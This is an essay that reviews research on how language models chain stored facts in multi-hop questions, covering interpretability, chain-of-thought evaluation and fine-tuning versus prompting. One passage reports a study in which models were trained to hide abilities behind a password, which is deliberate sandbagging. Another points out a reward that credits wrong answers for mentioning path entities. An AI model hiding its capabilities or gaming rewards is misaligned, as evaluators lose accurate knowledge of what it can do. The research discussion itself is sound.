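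Disabling the heads that mattered in all five languages, by replacing their output with an average, increased the loss on the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers. Random heads are a weak comparison, though, because most heads may contribute little to any given answer. Disabling heads that help with all factual questions would also do far more damage than disabling random ones. Measuring the damage to single-hop questions would show how specific these heads are to chaining.

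Multiplying the heads' output by up to two corrected as many as 51.7 per cent of the failures on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. The weights didn't change, so at least some of these failures must have come from how the model used its facts.

Kim and colleagues also excluded guessable questions more strictly than Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis did. Llama 3.1 70B answered 35 per cent (3,538) of the 10,059 English two-hop questions that passed the filters and for which it had answered both single-hop questions correctly. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis reported 76.3 per cent for a 70B Llama 3.1 model on what appears to be part of the same collection. The prompts also differed, but shortcuts may account for much of the gap.

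### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the clearest example of a model using a bridge. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and drew a graph of how the groups affect one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

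The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If Claude had relied only on the direct route, it should still have answered "Austin". The composer-swap test in the song example works the same way, but it changes a stored fact instead of a hidden state.

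A model can therefore compose an answer and take a shortcut to it at the same time. There may be no simple way to say which of the two produced a given answer, and the swap doesn't measure how much each contributed to the original response.

The example also can't show how often Claude answers by chaining facts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The graphs take as given where each attention head attends and so can't explain why the model moved the information about Texas to the end of the prompt.

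### When the answer appears before the bridge

The order in which the bridge and the answer appear is less clear for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops. For two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. In Llama 3, the bridge became decodable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. For four-hop questions, however, the final answer appeared earlier on average (layer 4.2) than the first bridge (layer 5.6).

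A network is very unlikely to have completed four lookups in sequence by then. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of the question makes likely answers available early, and that later attention steps select among them. Some of the early answers may also be guesses. The questions were limited to those whose single hops the model knew, but this doesn't exclude questions with common answers, which are easier to guess.

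The researchers also tested whether these early signals affect the answer. They added noise to the first entity in one run, then used states from that run to replace individual states in another. Disturbing early layers at the end of the question did more harm than disturbing the first entity in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. The early answer was present in both models but seems to have mattered mainly in GPT-J, the weaker model.

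### Following names in a prompt

When the prompt states the facts, a network can follow a chain by matching names. Guo and colleagues worked out how their three-layer transformer does this. Each prompt contained five two-hop chains, with one token for each entity, and ended with the first entity of the chain to follow. For example, a prompt might include "song → Shire" and "Shire → Conn", along with chains about other songs, and end with "song".

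| Layer | What attention does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each subject into the state of its object | "Shire" carries the label "song"; "Conn" carries the label "Shire" |
| 2 | Matches the last token to the object labelled with its name | The last token receives "Shire" |
| 3 | Matches "Shire" to the object with that label | The last token receives "Conn", the answer |

In the earlier guessing stage, the last token attended equally to all the objects, both bridges and endings. Because bridges also occur as subjects, the network could cancel them out, leaving only the five endings.

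Matching names one hop at a time needs k + 1 layers for k hops. Earlier theoretical work showed that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, but the network didn't learn that more efficient solution. If large models also follow one hop per layer or group of layers, they could run out of layers on long chains even when the prompt contains every fact. This might help explain why accuracy fell with chain length in Detkov and colleagues' test.

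The network relied on attention, and skipping the other step in each layer, which transforms each state on its own, made almost no difference. That step seems to matter much more with stored facts. In all six of Biran and colleagues' models, it made the answer the most probable token more often than attention did. The network therefore probably finds the next fact differently for the two kinds of question, since attention can fetch a supplied fact from the text but the weights have to produce a stored one. In both cases, the network has to carry the bridge from one lookup to the next.

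The evidence that large models match names in this way is indirect. Guo and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on prompts with one irrelevant chain would teach it a method that also works with more irrelevant chains. After training on 1,000 such prompts, the model did well with four. This result fits the method in the table, but it also fits other ways of matching names, and the researchers did not trace the circuit in Llama.

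### Recalled and supplied values in the same models

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied both kinds of information in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which improved the models' scores much as it had in Greenblatt's test. Some questions required recall, such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Others gave a system of equations in which each value depended on an earlier one.

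The logit lens showed intermediate values at the filler positions. When DeepSeek had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, usually both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so in those cases it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

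To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that differed only in the fact to recall. They copied the stored attention data (the keys and values that later tokens read) from the filler of one question, the source, into the filler of the other. The source question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. For the equations, the same procedure moved the source answer from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it in about 6 per cent of cases.

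The models therefore used intermediate values of both kinds, although the low rate of complete switches suggests that much of the information also reached the answer by other routes. These experiments involved arithmetic on the intermediate value. The researchers also decoded the bridge in two-hop questions, such as one asking for the last letter of an Indian state's capital, but did not report a transplant test for those questions.

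### Demonstrations and fine-tuning compared

Demonstrations and fine-tuning can give a model the same procedure but may change its internal states differently. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models the same examples either as demonstrations or as training data, then compared the outputs of the attention steps while the models produced their answers. The outputs from the two methods were fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones.

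Attention must differ somewhat between the two conditions, because the model can attend to demonstrations in only one of them. Comparing runs with two different sets of demonstrations would give a useful baseline. The difference seems to affect performance. Mishra and colleagues trained models to reproduce the attention outputs they had with demonstrations, then fine-tuned them on the right answers. With four examples, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a sentiment test was 90.4 per cent after this training, compared with 65.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.4 per cent with demonstrations in the prompt.

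StrategyQA, the task closest to chaining facts, has true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on four examples gave 52.4 per cent, little better than guessing. The extra training raised this to 62.4 per cent, and demonstrations gave 66.0 per cent. These results are for very small training sets, whereas Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis fine-tuned on more than 10,000 two-hop questions.

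The two methods look much more alike in a simpler setting. In *Learning without training* (2025), a transformer had to predict a value from input-output pairs. Putting the pairs in the prompt has the same effect as changing the network's weights, and this change was in nearly the same direction as the one produced by fine-tuning on those pairs. Demonstrations can therefore act much like training on some tasks, but Mishra and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they do so when language models answer questions.

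Other studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking, in which a model keeps track of information about entities in its prompt. The circuit for this task in Llama 7B also explained most of the performance of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version. Two other fine-tuned versions contained the same circuit but needed additional parts to reach their full accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found circuits for five mathematical tasks in Pythia 1.4B that accounted for most of the model's behaviour even before fine-tuning. In these cases, fine-tuning seems to have built on an existing process.

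Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to demonstrations. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, the fine-tuned model's second attention layer represented the type of attribute that the examples showed. The researchers could use these representations to steer the model towards a different attribute. The task needed only one hop, but a demonstration might similarly select the relations in a longer chain.

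None of these studies traced a two-hop question about stored facts through the same model with no example, with a demonstration, and after fine-tuning. An experimenter could do this with Llama 3.1 8B by replacing its representation of David Shire with that of John Lennon in each condition and counting how often the answer changes to Yoko Ono. Fine-tuning could raise accuracy by making the model chain facts more often, or mainly by teaching it common answers. The swap should work more often in the first case but not in the second.

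## When the model writes out its steps

When a model writes out its steps, anyone can read the bridge entity without the special tools needed to find it inside the network. Writing out the steps also makes the task easier, which changes what a comparison of prompting and fine-tuning measures.

### Two separate lookups

If a model is asked for the spouse of the composer of "It Goes Like It Goes", and each name is a single token, it might write its steps as follows.

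| Text so far | Next token | What the forward pass must do |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "The composer is" | David | Recall who composed the song |
| "The composer is David" | Shire | Complete the name |
| "The composer is David Shire. His spouse is" | Didi | Recall who Shire's spouse is |
| "The composer is David Shire. His spouse is Didi" | Conn | Complete the name |

No single pass has to do two lookups in sequence. When Balesni and colleagues' models answered directly, the bridge may have arrived too late or in an unusable form. In the third row, Shire's name enters the network at its first layer, which avoids both problems.

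Facts supplied in the prompt always had this advantage, since the bridge's name was already in the text. Written steps give stored facts the same advantage, which removes much of the difference in chaining between the two. They still differ in recall, because a model can copy a supplied fact but must retrieve a stored one in the right direction and from wording that elicits it.

The model must also choose the right relations. If it treats anyone who wrote part of the song as its composer, it may write down Norman Gimbel, the lyricist, and then name Gimbel's wife. Demonstrations and fine-tuning can both teach the model which relations to use, but they may still differ in how well they teach the procedure.

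The probability of a right answer has two parts:

P(e₃) = P(e₂) · P(e₃ | e₂) + Σ P(b) · P(e₃ | b),

where the sum covers every wrong bridge b that the model might write. If a model writes the right bridge 80 per cent of the time and then gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the first part is 72 per cent. Any accuracy above that comes from right answers that follow a wrong bridge, and an accuracy score doesn't separate the two.

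Writing out the steps can't make up for missing facts. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions. To answer one of them, a model must identify the author of *Candida* (Shaw), his country (Ireland) and the number of ways to choose three people from seven (35), then name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael). When models knew all four hops, they answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly without writing out the steps, and writing them out added 21.9 points. When they got three of the hops wrong, writing out the steps made almost no difference (−0.7 points). Every question involves some mathematics, so part of the gain probably comes from doing the calculation in writing.

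An early mistake can also cause later ones, but this explained few of the errors at the last hop. Models answering without written reasoning got the last hop wrong 33.0 per cent of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers, and 28.3 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the correct earlier answers.

### Checking the path against a graph

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, 2024) checked whether models that gave right answers had also written valid paths. They used 3,234 questions from two collections, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and GrailQA. About 90 per cent of the questions had two hops. The prompt contained five demonstrations with clearly separated steps.

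For each step a model wrote, a program looked for the closest fact in Freebase, a public knowledge graph with about 126 million facts. It scored the match by similarity of meaning and by whether the step contained the names of the fact's subject and object. A poor match counted as a factual error. A path was valid if it had no such errors, each step began where the previous one ended, and the last step reached the right answer.

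The table gives F1 scores, which also take account of refusals and badly formatted responses.

| Model | CWQ, answer | CWQ, path | GrailQA, answer | GrailQA, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

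Answers scored about 16 points higher than paths on average in both collections. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may know the answer without needing to reason. The GrailQA results broadly fit this pattern, but on CWQ the gap was slightly smaller for ChatGPT than for Qwen 7B. ChatGPT had the highest path score relative to its answer score in both collections.

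The checking program also made mistakes. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions, and the program had rejected 16 per cent of the reasoning they considered valid. Roughly correcting for both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances would raise ChatGPT's path score from 37 to about 42 and reduce the gap from 13 points to about 8. The GrailQA responses had no such review, and their path scores are so low that I suspect errors in the matching contributed, as well as errors by the models.

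A graph's answer can also differ from that of a reasonable chain. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT correctly wrote that the St. Louis Cardinals won and that their stadium in 1946 was Sportsman's Park. But the expected answer was Busch Stadium, the team's later home, and the paper presents ChatGPT's response as a hallucination.

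Recording the intended path with each question makes the model's steps easier to check. *Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez and Garcia, 2026) adds such paths to two existing datasets. In its task, the model must move through the graph one relation at a time, so a program can compare its route with the reference without interpreting sentences.

### Right steps with a wrong answer

A model can also answer each step correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* by supplying the facts in two documents, sometimes in different languages. For example, an English document might state that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in a film, and a French one that Temple was the US chief of protocol. The researchers removed every question that a model could answer without all the documents, so the remaining correct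 answers are unlikely to be simple guesses.

Gemma 3 27B answered the full two-hop questions and, separately, the two sub-questions of each. When the questions and documents were all in Chinese, it answered both sub-questions correctly for 18 per cent of the two-hop questions it got wrong. The figure was 14 per cent when everything was in English, and between 5 and 11 per cent when the languages were mixed. These are shares of the wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the compositionality gap.

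The opposite pattern was more common. Among the two-hop questions Gemma got right, it missed only the first sub-question in 7 per cent of cases when everything was in English, and in 33 per cent when the questions were in Chinese and the documents were in mixed languages. Gemma still seems to have used the first document in these cases, because removing that document's words made the right answer less probable, and adding other documents on similar topics sharply reduced accuracy. A wrong answer to a sub-question therefore doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. In Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's test, some of the right answers with a wrong hop may not have come from shortcuts either.

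Meng and colleagues then prompted the model with sub-questions. The model answered the first, and the researchers inserted its answer into the second. They then showed the model both sub-questions with its answers and asked the original question again. On questions where the model had answered both parts correctly but failed to combine them, the average F1 score rose from 7.2 to 39.8 per cent. Telling the model to think step by step helped less.

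This prompt supplies much of the procedure, because people had already divided each question into the right parts. The improvement may also look larger than it is, since the researchers measured it on questions the model had failed, where almost any useful change to the prompt would help, though they also found gains on the full set of questions. The score stayed below 40 per cent, which is odd because the second sub-question already asks for the final answer. Some of the remaining errors may be in the wording or language of the answer. In the mixed-language tests, replies in the wrong language were more common when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

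### Training on written paths

Researchers can train a model to write the steps itself instead of providing them each time. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write only the relations to follow, such as "composer, then spouse". A search program followed these relations through Freebase, the knowledge graph that supplied the facts, and the model chose an answer from the paths the program found.

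On CWQ, the tuned system's first answer was right 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for the original model given only the question. When the original model also received the retrieved paths, it scored 56.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from finding the right facts rather than from tuning the model that read them. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the method works for longer paths or new entities. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trained a model to write whole facts as well as relations. That model beat language models used alone even when it had no access to the graph, and it did better with access.

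Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly. They collected reasoning written by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on CWQ questions. In one version, the larger models saw only the question. In the other, they also saw relevant paths from Wikidata. The researchers tuned smaller models on about 3,400 examples of the first kind or 3,900 of the second. These are accuracies for a single attempt:

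| Qwen2.5 model and test | Question alone | Step-by-step prompt | Tuned on plain reasoning | Tuned on graph-guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, CWQ | 13.5% | 16.1% | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| 0.5B, WebQSP | 17.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| 32B, CWQ | 42.8% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| 32B, WebQSP | 62.1% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 32B, SimpleQA | 8.7% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 7.8% |

Tuning helped the smallest Qwen model on both tests but made the largest worse on WebQSP. The graph paths added little to plain reasoning, and the 32B model did worse with them on SimpleQA. The paper's headline gains of 6 to 14 points count a question as correct if any of 16 attempts is right. By that measure, a model that picked at random from ten answers would succeed 81 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would still need a way to choose the right attempt.

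They also report larger relative gains on questions of three or more hops. But they assumed that any SimpleQA question with no listed relations needed more than three hops. Some of these may be simple questions about obscure facts, so the larger gains are weak evidence about longer chains.

A multiple-choice score can make the effect of training look larger too. Training on about 10,300 four-hop questions raised Qwen3-8B's score on the *Omanic* test from 25.7 to 53.6 per cent. When the model had to answer without options, exact matches rose only from 9.3 to 11.0 per cent. Gu and colleagues argue that the training mainly taught the model to chain facts. They base this on the model becoming more certain as they supplied the answers to earlier hops. But a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of the untuned model with written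 steps.

### Longer paths in medicine

In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) tested a model on longer paths through a medical knowledge graph than those used in training. They turned random paths through the graph into 24,000 multiple-choice questions of one to three hops, each with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tuned QwQ-32B on these, then tested it on 3,675 questions of two to five hops. The tuned model clearly outperformed the original, which already wrote out its reasoning.

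The researchers let no path appear in both training and testing, but individual facts could appear in both. Both sets of questions also came from the same graph and the same process, so the tuned model could have learned the style of the questions. On four outside medical tests, the tuned model with a single attempt scored 5 points higher than the original model on one, 2 points higher on another, about the same on a third and 3 points lower on MedQA.

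Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training favours those with higher rewards. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, the reward was

R = R_answer + min(1.2c + 0.3m, 1.5).

R_answer is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The value of c is the share of distinct words from the path's entities that appear in the model's reasoning, and m is 1 if at least two of those words appear and 0 otherwise.

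This reward checks which entities the model mentions, but not whether it connects them correctly. A wrong answer that mentions every entity on the path earns 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none of them earns 0.1. A later system in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) avoids this by rewarding the path only when the answer is right.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 65.0 per cent before training, 70.9 per cent after tuning on written reasoning and 79.5 per cent after adding a reward for the answer alone. The path reward raised it to 82.2 per cent. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore didn't depend on the graph path. The last 2.7 points could also be partly chance, since results varied widely with the choice of rewards, and one combination that included the path reward scored only 55.2 per cent.

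The 14B version improved most on the longest paths. Compared with tuning alone, reinforcement learning added 7.5 points at four hops and 11.1 at five, although the training questions had at most three hops. This is evidence that the training carries over to longer paths, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new entities, because most test questions shared at least one fact with the training set.

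The five-hop questions also probably do not require five hops. The model scored 89.3 per cent on them, its best result for any length. One of the paper's examples concerns a 17-year-old with bone cancer who may need a drug to build muscle. The intended path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the model's reasoning. The model chose the right option, the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids, by comparing the four choices. It also wrote that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age". This is false, and if it were true, it would weaken the case for the model's answer.

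### What written steps reveal

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) deliberately trained models to produce wrong steps, and got many right answers after them. They fine-tuned small models on questions with the facts supplied. The steps in the training examples were either correct or wrong, but the final answer was always right. One question asked where a man had worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A Llama model trained on wrong steps cited a job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

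Training on wrong steps didn't consistently reduce answer accuracy. According to *Position* (2025), which summarises these experiments, it even produced better results than training on correct steps. The wrong steps never helped to predict the answer, so training encouraged the models to ignore them, and the models could still work out the answer from the facts in the prompt. A model that must recall the facts doesn't have them in its prompt, so its written steps may matter more.

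If a model writes "David Shire" and then "Didi Conn", it has probably stored both facts and can choose the right relations, but it may still be unable to combine them without writing out the steps. If it writes the wrong composer and then correctly names Conn, the written chain doesn't explain the answer. The model may have combined the facts internally, recalled the answer or guessed. If the model fails even when it writes out its steps, a wrong direct answer may come from a missing fact or a misunderstood question rather than an inability to chain facts internally.

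The composer swap can also test whether a model uses what it writes. An experimenter could stop the model after "The composer is David Shire", change the name to John Lennon and let it continue. But a model that still names Didi Conn in this test may have detected the change and corrected it, rather than ignored the written name.

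## Does a gain reveal an ability or create one?

In Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's test, Llama 3.1 8B answered more two-hop questions correctly with the best demonstration than when asked plainly, and still more after fine-tuning. The model may have been able to chain facts all along, or it may have learned to do so only from the demonstration or the training. Deciding between these explanations depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "able" means.

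### Two definitions of capability

A model's capability can be defined narrowly, as what it does in response to a plain request, or broadly, as what someone can get it to do within a stated budget of prompting or training. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's overall accuracy scores support different conclusions under the two definitions.

| Definition | Capability of the original model | What fine-tuning did |
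|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 16.3% | Created the whole gain |
| Budget of one demonstration | At least 19.1% | Created the part above what a demonstration can reach |
| Budget of Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's fine-tuning | At least 26.5% | Revealed the whole gain |

Under the narrow definition, every gain is a new capability, even one that comes from rewording the question. Under the broad definition, if the budget is large, a newly learned capability can count as one the model already had. Wang and colleagues' small network started with random weights and learned to chain familiar facts, so with a budget as large as its training run, it would count as having that capability before it knew any facts. A useful budget has to be much smaller than the training needed to teach the task to a model without the ability, so an experimenter needs some idea of how much training that would take.

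### A demonstration leaves the weights unchanged

One argument says that prompting can only reveal abilities:

1. A demonstration leaves the weights unchanged.
2. It contains none of the facts that the question needs.
3. With the same weights and no new facts, a model can improve only by using an ability it already had.
4. Any gain from a demonstration was therefore already within reach.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is usually true, but an experimenter should check that the demonstration's answer isn't also a common answer in the test, because then the model could copy it.

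The third premise is the doubtful one, because a prompt can supply a procedure. Loading a program doesn't change a computer's circuits, but we wouldn't say the computer contained the program beforehand. A long prompt could likewise teach a model a method it would never have used. A single demonstration can convey much less. It can indicate which relations to follow and in what order, but if the model must answer immediately, it still has to do both lookups using its existing weights. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe for latent reasoning, as long as the gain comes from chaining and not from a better answer format.

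An experimenter could separate the two by using a demonstration with the same layout but only one hop. If it helps as much as a two-hop demonstration, the model needed the format. Jin and colleagues' result with Ouro-1.4B suggests that it needed the format, since solved examples corrected its answers to one-line programs but barely lengthened the chains it could follow.

Demonstrations can also do harm. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models pairs of words marked with signs. In one task, an asterisk meant replacing each word with its opposite, and a hash sign meant swapping the two words. With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The models already knew many opposites but had to learn from the prompt what each sign meant.

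More examples with both signs raised accuracy, but more examples of the single operations generally lowered it. One 13-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to match the question to examples with a similar sign and then perform only the operation in those examples. When the examples of the full task used unrelated signs, adding single-operation examples made little difference.

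The weights didn't change, so the models can't have lost an ability. A low score after a demonstration, such as Llama's with the JSON example, may only mean that the demonstration led the model to use the wrong procedure. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy by rewriting the single-operation examples as full solutions with a special symbol for the missing step. This suggests that the models had trouble identifying where each operation belonged. A helpful demonstration may likewise work by keeping a model from answering only one hop.

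### Fine-tuning carries over to new entities

A second argument starts from the success of fine-tuning:

1. The training and test questions share no bridge entities.
2. The fine-tuned model does better on the test.
3. Only a general skill could carry over to bridge entities that were absent from training.
4. Fine-tuning therefore gave the model a general skill or released one it already had.

The first two premises hold for Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's first dataset. The third doesn't, because nearly all the test questions repeat a relation pair from training, and a model could learn a separate rule for each pair. It could learn to guess the official language of a person's country from the person's name, so that "Giuseppe" suggests Italian. This rule works for people the model has never heard of, without identifying the country. Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion wouldn't settle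 whether training created the ability or revealed one the model already had.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance on a familiar task without helping it generalize more than a prompt does. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial grammars, so the models couldn't rely on facts from pretraining. The grammars generate strings of symbols using rules, such as one that allows a certain part of a string to be either 987 or 87. The researchers gave 18 models the same kind of strings either as training data or in the prompt, with no instructions. They then checked whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with a single error.

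On this test, a score of 1 means the model separates the two kinds of string perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for instance), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better than prompting in most models when both used the same number of strings.

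This advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the grammar after the models had learned it. Both methods worked well only on the closest variant, which had one altered rule. If relation pairs behave like grammars, a fine-tuned model could beat a prompted one on familiar pairs but not on new ones.

The comparison with relation pairs is loose, since learning a grammar involves no bridge entity. Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did generalise better on a dataset of ordinary English, though they suspect some models had seen that dataset in pretraining. In the grammar experiments, the two methods produced less similar probabilities for the same strings as the number of examples grew. Two versions of a model can therefore both do well on a task but have learned it differently.

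### Failure after fine-tuning

The third argument concerns models that still fail:

1. The model fails the test after fine-tuning.
2. If the model had the ability, this fine-tuning would have brought it out.
3. The model therefore lacks the ability.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which researchers can rarely check. Training can fail on a model that has the ability if the learning rate is unsuitable or the training damages the stored facts. One way to check is to try the training method on a model known to have the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning was the best way to recover them without it. If a training method can't recover a two-hop ability hidden like this, its failure on another model is only weak evidence that the other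 model lacks the ability.

A training method may also fail because the data lack the right examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, where each part required the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved accuracy substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the parts separately.

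The successful runs show that these models could learn to chain problems, though the failed runs alone might have suggested otherwise. But the models may have learned to do this from the two-part examples, so their success doesn't prove that they already had the ability. The paper also notes that its results are in tension with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

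*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each but seldom did better on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that training on combined tasks carries over to the component skills more easily than training on those skills carries over to combined tasks. A model that fails two-hop questions after training on single facts may therefore just need practice with chains, and its failure shows only that it did not gain the ability with the amount of training the experimenter tried.

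### Learning curves with controls

Researchers faced the same problem before large chat models existed. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models trained to fill in missing words, first without fine-tuning and then after fine-tuning on growing numbers of examples, from 62 to about 4,000 in most cases. They assumed that a model with a useful ability should need only a few examples.

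They compared these learning curves with two kinds of control. One removed or scrambled the language of the task. The other was a simpler baseline model with pretrained word vectors but none of BERT's or RoBERTa's pretrained layers.

On one task, the model was given two people's ages and had to say whether the first person was "younger" or "older" than the second. The largest RoBERTa model was right 98 per cent of the time with no fine-tuning. It did far worse when the researchers removed everything but the numbers and replaced the answers with nonsense words, so it had been relying on language learned in pretraining.

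Another task asked how often something is true, such as whether a rhinoceros "never" or "always" has fur. Fine-tuning raised the same model's score from 14 to 55 per cent, but the baseline reached 56 per cent. The training examples probably taught the model most of what it needed, so the gain is weak evidence of a hidden ability.

The researchers also tested composition with questions such as when John Lennon's band first formed. They trained the models on all the single facts before training them on two-hop questions. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The best pretrained model scored 53 per cent and the baseline 54, so there was no sign that BERT or RoBERTa could chain facts in a way the baseline could not. Much newer models can chain facts, but a score well above chance can still be misleading without a baseline.

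Talmor and colleagues treated success without fine-tuning as evidence of a skill, but they did not treat failure as evidence that the skill was missing, because the wording might have caused the failure. *Life after BERT* (2022), which reused their tasks, gives the same warning. Even when a model succeeds, its skill can be narrower than it appears. When a sentence compared years of birth but contained numbers typical of ages, RoBERTa's accuracy was 12 per cent. It kept treating the person with the larger number as the older one.

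### Measuring what the training data add

A learning curve shows how quickly a model improves, but not how much information it takes from the data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (January 2026), Donoway, Joren and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in bits. If the model gives the right answer probability p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1 and 4 bits when p is 1/16.

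Suppose Alice has the questions and answers of a training set, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of the model. Alice sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so expected answers need short messages. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total length of Alice's messages minus the cost of the same number of new answers under the final model:

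EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the weights θᵢ₋₁, before the model trains on that answer. The number of training examples is n, and L_test is the average loss on a new answer under the final weights θ*. The difference is the information from the training answers that helps the model predict new ones.

Suppose two models start by guessing among 16 equally likely answers, a loss of 4 bits per answer, and both end with a loss of 0.5 bits per answer. Model A improves after 10 examples and model B after 600. The loss on each example before the improvement is 3.5 bits higher than it would be under the final model, so A's EDL is 10 × 3.5 = 35 bits and B's is 600 × 3.5 = 2,100 bits. If training stops before a model improves, its EDL is zero.

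| Training examples | Model A: total EDL | Model A: per example | Model B: total EDL | Model B: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 bits | 3.5 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 100 | 35 bits | 0.35 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1,000 | 35 bits | 0.035 | 2,100 bits | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 35 bits | 0.0035 | 2,100 bits | 0.21 |

The models' scores match both before training and after 10,000 examples, but B needed 60 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues interpret a steady fall in EDL per example as a sign of elicitation, and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. They report that when they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, EDL per example on a later task fell steadily instead of rising at first.

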